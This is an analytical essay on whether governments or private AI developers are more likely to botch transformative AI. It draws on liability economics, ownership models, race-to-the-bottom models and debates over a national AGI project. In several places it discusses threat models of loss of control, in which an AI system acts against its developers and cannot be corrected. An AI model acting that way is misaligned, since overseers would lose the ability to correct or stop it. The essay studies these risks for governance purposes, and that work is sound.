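# Whether governments or private developers are more likely to botch transformative AI

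## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems today. Governments regulate these firms, buy from them and increasingly want a say in what they release. Some writers want or expect a state to take over this work, while others think a takeover would make a disaster more likely. They disagree about whether governments or private developers are more likely to cause lasting harm through error, haste, secrecy or abuse of power.

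Companies have a record with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but states have no such record that outsiders can inspect. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no national government publicly operating a frontier effort. Claims about how a state would handle transformative AI therefore rest on theory, or on how states have handled other dangerous technologies.

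The standard definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Karnofsky (2016). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or it could drive the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

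Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would very probably pass this test. Karnofsky meant his term to be wider, though, and the difference matters here because, as in the surveillance example, a ruler could entrench himself with a system that falls well short of AGI. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, for AGI with the potential to affect the economy, the labour market and national security profoundly. Much of the debate is about AGI in this narrower sense.

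Neither definition is precise. Open Philanthropy, the organisation Karnofsky was writing for, later reported that most newcomers misunderstood his, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the harder problem that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Governments and private developers can still be compared despite this vagueness, as long as both are trying to build the same thing.

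### What counts as botching

A developer botches transformative AI when the developer's own errors or choices while developing the technology cause serious, lasting harm. The harm can take four main forms.

- **Loss of control**: an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.
- **Misuse by those in charge**: the people who command the AI, whether officials or executives, use it to seize or entrench power.
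- **Proliferation**: dangerous capabilities reach others through theft, leaks or release.
- **War**: the project alarms a rival state enough to provoke an attack, or its own government uses it to start one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) contains a similar list. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Its categories are loss of control, misuse, war and "lock-in", meaning that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. "Misuse" covers malicious or careless actors, such as terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon, and is closest to proliferation in the list above. Abuse by rulers falls under "lock-in". Barnett and Scher treat proliferation as something that makes the other dangers worse. The list above counts it as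 an outcome because a developer that lets its system escape has already lost any say in what happens next.

Barnett and Scher also compare the risks of a national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI, with those of a "light-touch" world, in which companies continue much as they do now. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both. They rate the risk of misuse as low for the national project and high for the companies, mainly because a central project can impose safeguards and limit the spread of the technology. The risks of war and lock-in are rated high for the national project and moderate for the companies. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they reject both arrangements in favour of an international halt. The comparison is still useful because neither developer is rated safer on every risk.

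The words "own errors or choices" in the definition need care when outsiders contribute to the failure. A developer that ignored known weaknesses in its security has botched if spies steal its model, but the case for saying so is much weaker if it had the best defences anyone could have built. Whether a war counts also depends on what the developer did, since a rival might attack a project that posed no real threat to it.

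Delay and waste do not count as botching by themselves. A project can run years late and far over budget and leave the world no worse off than if nobody had started it. Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail, and they think "many" of them, though not all, would be catastrophic. For example, the project might run out of computing power, or the current technique might not scale to human-level intelligence. Such failures do harm if people lose benefits they would otherwise have had, such as medical treatments, or if a more dangerous developer gets there first. Anyone who criticizes the state for slowness has to show that one of these would follow. Slowness could even help, if the extra time goes into making the system safe.

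### Between a private company and a state project

A private developer is a company that owns its AI systems and decides, within the law, how to train and release them. A state project is AI development that a government owns or directs, even if companies do the work. Most realistic arrangements fall between these two, and more government ownership does not always mean more government control.

| Arrangement | Who owns the AI | Who decides on training and release |
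|---|---|---|
| Regulated company | Private shareholders | The company, within general law |
| Defence contractor | Private shareholders | The company, under a dominant government buyer and strict security rules |
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | The company and the state, with the state's part growing |
| State shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | Depends on the voting rights attached to the state's shares |
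| Government-owned laboratory with a contractor as operator | The state | The state sets the task; the contractor manages the daily work |
| Full state ownership | The state | Officials |

A government can have a lot of control over a company without owning it. The US government typically holds no direct stake in defence firms such as Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, but Bostrom points out that it controls them more tightly than it does almost any other private business. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance and what the companies may share with foreigners, and places its own staff in their plants to check on production. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make them put its orders first.

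A state can also own part of a company but have little control over it, and owning a share can weaken its oversight. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites Washington's stake in the chipmaker Intel and reported talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI. He would keep such holdings passive, in a separate public fund with limited voting rights or none. He worries that a government that is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once may go easy on it. Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that investors would see a government stake as a sign that government contracts were on the way.

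At several American nuclear weapons laboratories, the government owns the laboratory and a contractor operates it. This kind of laboratory counts as a state project because the state owns the site and sets the mission, though it is easy to mistake for a private one since the staff work for the contractor.

Predictions differ on how a country might move along this range. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would bring the leading laboratories together under its own control. Cheng (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unrealistic. He expected national security worries to push the government into taking control step by step, through many separate policies, with only as much control at each step as it thought it needed. It could begin with reports and inspections, then require approval for large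 training runs, vet the researchers, classify their work, place its own people on company boards and, at the extreme, buy the companies outright.

His case against outright seizure is partly practical. The parent companies are among the largest in the world, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition with the country's lead. And if licences and contracts give the government what it wants, it has little reason to bear the cost of owning the laboratories. In the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author drew the main lesson that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it.

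A commenter on the post pointed out that most American industries are regulated a good deal and nobody calls them nationalised, so a few government contracts or safety inspections hardly deserve the label "soft nationalisation". The author agreed about many of the milder levers. The term seems best kept for cases where the state's growing powers start to displace the company's own decisions.

By mid-2026, Washington and the AI companies were disputing who may authorise a release, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treated nationalisation as a process already under way. The article describes three stages. In the first, the state learns what the labs are doing through reporting and model testing. In the second, it attaches conditions to some training runs and releases. In the third, some development work becomes classified, the military comes to depend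 on the models, and the government gets priority over computing power. The state would seize the labs only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Beijing, by contrast, is said to have less need to own private firms because it already has so many ways of steering them, from model registration to the allocation of computing power.

If this thesis is right, the practical choice is rarely between an independent company and a government ministry, and blame is harder to assign. Suppose officials press a company to release a model early for military use, and the model causes a disaster. The state made the decision that mattered, even though the company owned the model. A sensible rule is to attribute a botch to whoever controlled the relevant decision, or to both if they shared control.

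### Why the ranking depends on the weights

People who knew the risks perfectly could still disagree about which developer is worse. The example below uses invented numbers, not estimates, to show this. In it, at most one of the outcomes can happen, so their probabilities can be added. The example omits war to keep the sum short.

| Outcome (invented figures) | State project | Company |
|---|---|---|
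| Loss of control | 10% | 15% |
| Misuse by those in charge | 10% | 4% |
| Proliferation | 3% | 6% |
| Total chance of a botch | 23% | 25% |
| Score with misuse counted double | 33 | 29 |

If all outcomes are weighted equally, the company is slightly more likely to botch transformative AI. Doubling the weight of misuse, because a dictatorship backed by AI might never end, makes the state the worse choice by 33 to 29. These weighted totals are scores, not probabilities. The state becomes the worse choice once misuse counts for more than one and a third times as much as the other outcomes. Someone who fears loss of control most, because it could end in extinction, might double the weight of that outcome instead, which makes the company worse by 40 to 33.

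Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats AI takeover, proliferation, concentrated power and the identity of the winner as separate matters, and finds the trade-offs between them very hard. Two people could accept every probability in such an analysis and still recommend opposite policies because they weight the outcomes differently. The weights are irrelevant only if one kind of developer does worse on every outcome.

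The assumption that only one outcome can happen is also false in practice. A stolen model gives a rival a better chance of catching up, which makes the original developer hurry, and hurrying makes loss of control more likely. Adding up the risks as if they were separate would count parts of that chain twice.

### What a fair comparison needs

The government and private developers being compared should be working with similar technology. If a state's weapons plant has a worse safety record than a private power station, the cause may be the weapons work rather than state control.

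The public and private projects being compared should also face similar oversight. A private plant with an independent inspector may well be safer than a public plant that inspects itself, but the inspector could account for the whole difference. The same holds for proposals about the future, where people may compare their preferred model at its best with the other at its worst. Bostrom insists on comparing arrangements that have a realistic chance of happening. Forethought compares a central project with well-regulated companies, which is a much harder test for the project than a comparison with unregulated ones.

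States also take on the most dangerous and most secret work, often because no company could or would. The danger makes states look worse than they are, since any operator of a bomb factory would have more serious accidents than a maker of household goods. But some of their accidents never come to light because the work is secret, which makes their record look better. There is no general way to tell which effect is larger.

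Finally, the comparison depends on the number of developers. If, again with invented figures, each of three companies has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A single state project with a 10% chance would be twice as dangerous as any one company but safer than the three together. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to specify whether they mean one company or the whole industry.

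No body of evidence meets all these conditions. Economic and strategic theory can show which way profit, budgets and rivalry push a developer, though seldom how strongly. Arguments about tyranny can identify the checks that would stop a ruler or an executive from abusing AI, but no AI has yet been powerful enough to test those arguments. Accident and violation rates at public and private plants come closest to a controlled comparison, but they involve mature technologies that inspectors understand well. Histories of state programmes and corporate disasters can show step by step how secrecy or cost-cutting led to harm. They cannot give frequencies, because historians seldom write about plants that had no accidents. Only the events of 2025 and 2026 concern frontier AI itself. They are direct evidence about companies, but they mostly show how governments behave as regulators, customers and investors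 rather than as developers.

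## Economic theory: profit, public budgets and care

A company that spends $10 million on testing an AI model bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit may go to strangers whom an accident would have hurt. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A company that looks only at profit will stop testing when spending another $1 on it would save the company less than $1, even if it would save outsiders $100.

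Profit gives a company some reasons to be careful. Customers leave if a model deletes their files, and a scandal can bring down the share price. But these losses bear little relation to the damage a serious botch would do. If thieves copy a model and use it to shut down hospitals, patients may die, which is a much greater harm than the developer's loss of sales and reputation.

### Liability and the judgment-proof company

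The usual legal remedy for harm is to make whoever causes it pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this remedy weakens as the possible harm grows. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident for which he would owe $100,000 like one for which he would owe $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is planning a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

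Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets y, smaller than L, instead minimizes x + p(x)y, so it chooses its level of care as if the loss were only as large as its assets. By contrast, Shavell (2005) explains that a party whose assets at least match the possible harm takes up the activity only when the benefit exceeds the expected harm, and then takes the right amount of care.

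Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident would do $10 billion of damage and that its probability is 1 divided by the number of millions spent on care. Society would want the company to spend $100 million, which brings the probability down to 1%. A company worth $400 million would spend only $20 million and accept a probability of 5%. (Like Shavell's model, this ignores the fact that money spent on care leaves less for the victims to collect.)

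These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. This gives a poorer company a stronger incentive to be careful, since meeting the standard frees it from liability. In the example, a company would meet a $100 million standard once it owned $2.5 billion, a quarter of the possible damage. But a court has to know what due care is, and there is no settled standard for frontier models. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on work that is too dangerous to be worth doing.

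Limited liability adds another cap, because shareholders can lose only what they put in, even if the company loses everything it owns. A rich parent company can therefore limit its losses by placing its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the shareholders pay, which helps if they have money and can control what the subsidiary does.

Compulsory insurance could be a better answer if the insurer can see how careful the company is, because the premium would then make the company pay for the expected harm in advance. Shavell found that it doesn't work otherwise. The company has full cover at a fixed price and no reason to take care, which is worse than leaving its own assets at stake. He thought insurers could easily check whether a plant had installed a safety device but might not be able to tell how well it trained its operators.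 An insurer of frontier AI would face the harder kind of task, because it would have to judge how thoroughly a company had tested a new model.

Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks too. A minimum asset requirement shuts out small companies that would have been willing to pay for the harm they are expected to cause. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and it does not make companies pay for accidents that happen despite the rules. The threat of prison deters people who have little money to lose, but imprisonment is costly. Pommey (2026) shows that when the people who make up a firm cannot pay a fine in full, the regulator's results depend on how it divides the fine among them.

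The largest AI developers are rich enough to pay the damages from a very large accident, so the judgment-proof problem is mild for harms of that size. But no company could pay the damages from a permanent dictatorship, and after human extinction nobody would be left to file a lawsuit.

### Why a government agency may be no more careful

A government can raise taxes, so it is seldom judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. But taxpayers pay the damages, not the officials who decide how much care to take. Those officials respond to their agency's budget, their own careers and the chance of ending up in court.

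A company that keeps failing runs out of money, but a failing government agency may be given more. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied command economies, used the term "soft budget constraint" for cases where an organisation spends freely because it expects someone to cover its losses. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the research that grew out of the idea.

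One explanation for rescues is that refusing them makes no sense once the first money is spent. Say a government spends $10 billion on a project that should bring $12 billion in benefits, and the project then needs another $8 billion. The government would not have started the project at a price of $18 billion. But it can't recover the first $10 billion, and the benefits still exceed the remaining $8 billion, so it pays. A manager who foresees this has less reason to avoid the mistakes that cause overruns.

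A soft budget can also make a developer safer. A company close to bankruptcy may release a model early because it would not survive a delay, while an agency that is sure of next year's money can wait. Companies can have soft budgets too, since one whose models the army depends on may expect the government to rescue it.

People are rewarded at work for what their superiors can see. Ministers notice when a system launches on time, but they can hardly notice an accident that good engineering prevented, so officials are tempted to put the deadline ahead of safety. Company managers face much the same temptation because they answer to investors, so this gives little reason to think either governments or private developers are more likely to botch transformative AI.

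Fear of blame can make officials either too strict or too lax. Officials who approve other people's products tend to be too strict, because the public blames them for approving harmful products but seldom for blocking useful ones. Officials who run their own projects can also avoid blame by hiding faults, or by having a committee sign every decision so that no single person is responsible for it.

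US law gives government agencies protections from lawsuits that companies lack. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the government consents to suits over many kinds of negligence, but not over officials' discretionary policy decisions. Officials could well argue that deciding when to release a powerful AI model falls under this exception.

An agency may also have no independent regulator. If one office of a government inspects another office's project, the government has to punish itself, and its leader may be able to dismiss the inspector. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, wrote that during DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, inspectors general lost their jobs and officials avoided or ignored rules on transparency and privacy. A legislature can create an inspector whom the executive cannot dismiss, but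 that inspector could still publish little about a secret project.

### Are governments poor stewards?

Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a much-discussed LessWrong post, uses weaknesses like these to make a general case against government control of AI. He distinguishes misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests of their own accord, and he thinks governments are bad at managing both risks.

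Tabarrok argues that elected officials gain little from preventing harm that would fall abroad or after they have left office, and in his view that includes nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe. Public debt and climate change are earlier examples of governments pushing burdens onto the future. Military rivalry adds to the problem, because rules for private AI leave a government free to build weapons with the same technology. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments held back the civil industry while they raced one another to build bombs.

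He also doubts that successful campaigns for regulation stay successful. Environmentalists won strong American laws in the 1970s, and those laws now delay wind and solar farms while exempting oil and gas. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market think tank CEI, makes the related complaint that the debate about AI safety ignores the federal government's own use, funding and militarisation of AI.

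Much of this concerns governments as regulators. A government could regulate companies clumsily and still run a careful laboratory, or the other way round. Only the point about military rivalry applies directly to state projects.

Tabarrok also has to show that companies do better. When a commenter objected that firms care only about the next quarter's profit, he answered that a retiring farmer will not exhaust his soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician at the end of a term has nothing to sell. This is a good reply, but the farmer protects the soil because a buyer will pay for it, and he has no such reason to keep his fertiliser out of the neighbours' river. Share prices make a company care about future losses that it will have to pay for, but it would never pay for many of the losses from botching transformative AI.

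His claim that officials will ignore catastrophic risk is too strong, because voters would be among the victims. A 1% chance of human extinction is an expected loss of more than three million American lives, so even a US government that cared only about living Americans would have ample reason to act. But voters mostly punish failures they have already seen. There might be no election after a first loss of control, and voters cannot judge a secret project.

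Courts can stop an unlawful programme, force officials to disclose records and award damages. Tabarrok's own example is evidence that the law can bind a state tightly, since he says environmental laws regulate the federal government more strictly than anything else. If campaigners can hold up a public railway in court, they might also hold up a public training run. But judges tend to defer to the government on military secrets, and a state AI project would probably have many.

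Other writers share some of these doubts about government but still want rules. In the discussion under the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that regulation often misfires but thought a world without it would be in even more danger. At a minimum, he wanted developers to be required to report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal think tank, a sceptic of AI regulation in general complains about writers who support targeted rules on catastrophic risk in principle but oppose them when an actual bill comes up.

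*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy rules for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently in case it has to. That would help if the problem is incompetence, but it would do much less about a government that wants AI weapons and knows how to get them.

### A model with an answer for each side

On the argument so far, either kind of developer could be the more careless. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should use its own employees to provide a service and when it should hire a contractor, with prisons as the main example. The model rests on the fact that no contract covers everything, so whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

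A manager can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e), but it also lowers quality by b(e), in ways that the contract does not cover and a court could not verify. Each unit of effort costs 1, so the net benefit to society is c(e) − b(e) − e. If c′ and b′ stand for the extra saving and the extra damage from a little more effort, the manager keeps going until:

- in the ideal case, c′ − b′ = 1;
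- under private ownership, c′ = 1;
- under public ownership, (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1.

The private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so he keeps the savings and ignores the damage. A public manager needs approval from the government, which counts the damage as well as the savings. Lambda (λ) is the share of the net gain that the government cannot get without this particular manager. The two bargain and split that share equally, which is why λ is divided by 2. It is 1 if he is irreplaceable and 0 if anyone else could carry out his ideas, in which case he has no reason to make the effort.

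Take λ = 1 and savings of c = 4√e. The results then depend on how much damage the cuts do:

| Damage to quality | Effort: ideal | Effort: private | Effort: public | Net benefit: ideal | Net benefit: private | Net benefit: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2√e | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b = 0.5√e | 3.06 | 4 | 0.77 | 3.06 | 3 | 2.30 |

In the first row, the damage is half as large as the savings. The private owner cuts costs so hard that society gains nothing, and the public operator does better although it hardly tries to cut them. In the second row, the damage is an eighth of the savings, so the private owner's cost-cutting is mostly useful. With these functions, the two operators do equally well when the damage is exactly a third of the savings.

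The full model also includes effort to improve quality. A private owner gets half the value of an improvement, because the government has to agree to pay for it. The public manager gets λ/2 of the value, which is usually less. Private ownership is therefore attractive where invention matters and a contract can specify quality. Hart and colleagues give weapons production as an example, since a buyer can test whether a weapon performs as promised.

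They come to the opposite conclusion about armed forces and the nuclear arsenal. A private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or to use them against the country, unless the government paid. A general could make the same threats, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a private owner to break the contract. A narrow AI product, such as a program that finds faults in software, resembles the weapons case, while an AI system powerful enough to defeat an army looks more like the nuclear arsenal.

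### Unmeasured quality in AI safety

For an AI developer, cutting costs can mean shorter tests, fewer safety staff or an earlier release. The unmeasured quality is the safety work that outsiders cannot check. A rule can require a company to test for dangerous behaviour, but it is much harder to require testers to be thorough, or managers to listen to an engineer who wants to stop a training run. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to AI companies that the government regulates but does not hire.

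Their account of prisons shows how an operator can use such gaps. Accreditation standards for American prisons often require a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy must contain. ESMOR, the private operator of an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, hired guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses, which its contract allowed. It also broke the contract by training its guards too little. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

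The injury figures are weaker evidence than the story. A Tennessee state report counted 214 injuries over 15 months at a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. The state played down the difference because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and it rated all three highly overall. A comparison of three prisons shows at most that the danger in the model is real.

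Better measurement of safety would strengthen the case for private developers, because they could no longer save money on it unnoticed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the research institute RAND's scale of five security levels for protecting AI models from theft. A regulator can require a level and send an inspector to check that a developer meets it. It is much harder to write a comparable scale for whether a model will stay under human control.

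Competition does not solve this problem. In the model, competition among private suppliers produces the best possible result if customers can judge quality for themselves. An AI company's customers can judge whether its AI writes good software, but they cannot easily judge how likely it is to cause a disaster, and most of the victims would not be customers. Fear of being overtaken by rivals may also push developers to take less care.

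### Where the model fails

The model assumes that nobody runs short of money, which rules out the judgment-proof problem. It also assumes that the damage from extra cost-cutting never exceeds the savings. That is reasonable for many public services, but cutting a few weeks of testing from an AI system could contribute to a loss thousands of times larger than the savings. Dropping both assumptions would strengthen the case for public ownership, as long as the government refused to approve such cuts.

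That condition is the weakest point in applying the model to AI. The basic version assumes that officials want what is good for society, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who do not. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a profitable contract than a manager will for an insecure public job. Politicians who use public jobs to reward supporters privatise too little.

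The first row of the table can be extended to a government that wants powerful AI quickly for military reasons, which neither case covers. Suppose the government ignores the damage to quality but still shares the savings equally with its manager. His effort rises from 0.25 to 1, which happens to be the ideal level, because his weak incentive offsets the government's indifference. If the government also runs a crash programme and gives him all the savings, his effort rises to 4 and the net benefit falls to 0, the same as under private ownership. In this example public ownership protects society if the government cares about safety or its managers have little reason to hurry, and a crash programme removes both protections.

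Belfield prefers a partnership of companies, the United States and its allies, which he expects to be safer and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by a single state. Allied governments could object to risks that the United States alone would accept, but only if they had real power to stop the work and were not in the same hurry.

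## Theory of racing, secrecy and awareness of risk

A developer without rivals can spend as long as it likes on safety, but one that fears being overtaken may skip tests it knows are useful. Its rival may then skip its own tests, starting a race to the bottom. Companies and countries both face this pressure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a country may go without safety measures if it thinks other countries have none. Handing AI to the state would replace a race between companies with a race between countries, so the choice depends partly on which race is worse.

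### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

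A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when se/μ = 1/n, so equilibrium safety is the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne).

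When μ = 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Two hostile states with an enmity of 1 also choose 0.5. Merging the companies into a national project that faces one foreign rival therefore does not improve safety if enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. If enmity stayed at 0.4, both projects would choose total safety. If the companies started with an enmity of 0.3 and it rose to 1 after the merger, safety would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

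Nobody has measured e. States plausibly mind losing more than companies do, since a government may fear for its survival, while the shareholders of a losing company still live in a country that benefits from the winner's AI. But the example is too favorable to the companies, because American firms already have Chinese competitors and their government already cares who wins.

The model also leaves out incompetence. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety and always achieve it, which is unrealistic. The model also lets only the winner cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness can hurt everyone.

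### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for the two examples, again with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Five companies, e = 0.4 | Two states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 60% | 67% |

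When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

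This finding would count in favour of secret projects, but it rests on the strong assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a better score only improves the odds, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and this usually outweighs the extra risk when they discover that they are close.

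Both models are also limited because each team decides once and cannot respond to its rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time and watch whether the other has stopped. If the danger is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other does too. But if the firms are too slow to detect a stop, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to follow its example in time. Faster detection does not always help, because firms that trust each other only moderately may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

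The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets the firms slow down and speed up again. There, too, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that conceals its best systems until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. These models seem closer to the real situation than one with a single blind choice, because building transformative AI takes years and rivals respond to one another. The models are about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think they might also apply to the United States and China. If so, joint restraint would be harder to sustain between two classified national projects than between two developers whose progress is visible.

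### One project and its rival abroad

A national project would end most of the racing between American companies, even if the government did not buy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts and to control who gets computing power. That could amount to a ban on large training runs outside the project.

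Forethought expects the gain from this to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the point about regulation. In its baseline example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

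The 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario rather than data, so only the direction of the result deserves much weight. Still, the common rule achieves what people hope a merger would, while keeping the companies separate. A lab that holds back alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Competition can also push companies to be safer, which people in the field call a race to the top. Forethought gives the examples of companies looking for faults in each other's systems, or publishing safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers cannot easily judge the risk of a disaster, however, so this kind of competition may reduce the worst dangers least.

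The effect on the race with China could go either way. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get further ahead and have time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a large American bureaucracy with fewer competing ideas might waste the advantage. Forethought adds that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop, even with a comfortable lead.

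A longer lead may not make everyone safer, because the lagging state also has choices. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap raises the risk, according to the summary of this research by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If that is right, a bigger American lead would be reassuring only as long as relations with China were tolerable.

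Centralisation would also change how easily others could steal the AI. Thieves would mainly want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, because a copy gives them the system without the expense of developing it. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and access to the government's best protection. Forethought expects it to face heavier attacks too, which might also come earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it would have more staff a spy could recruit and more buildings to guard. Instead of centralising, the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

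Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but a more tempting target. A single project would therefore do more to keep them from terrorists and small states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. This gives a state project a real but limited advantage in preventing proliferation.

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very unsure. It puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many colleagues do, and thinks a government project would not reduce that risk by much. Someone who puts the risk much higher and thinks Washington could neither regulate nor secure several companies could use the same analysis to argue for a single project.

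### Aschenbrenner's project and the Manhattan trap

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government AI project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He thinks the need for security is reason enough for one. In his view, no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights. Protecting them would take government vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces and physical protection for the data centres. Without these measures, a careful company's safety precautions would be pointless, because the thieves would choose their own when they ran the stolen system.

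He also expects competition to keep companies from slowing down during the most dangerous period, when AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. A merged project could use some of its lead for safety work, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results look ambiguous. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions. He admits he is not confident that a government project would make them well, but he claims that leaving them to startups would be worse and that the government will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should.

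*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the prediction. Electricity, steel and computing are essential to armies, but governments mostly buy them from private producers, because large-scale nationalisation is expensive and a state does not need it to keep its secrets. Military importance alone therefore does not lead to state control. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like a nuclear weapon than like electricity. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues instead that his forecast could help bring about the race he describes, by teaching officials to see AI as a contest for national survival.

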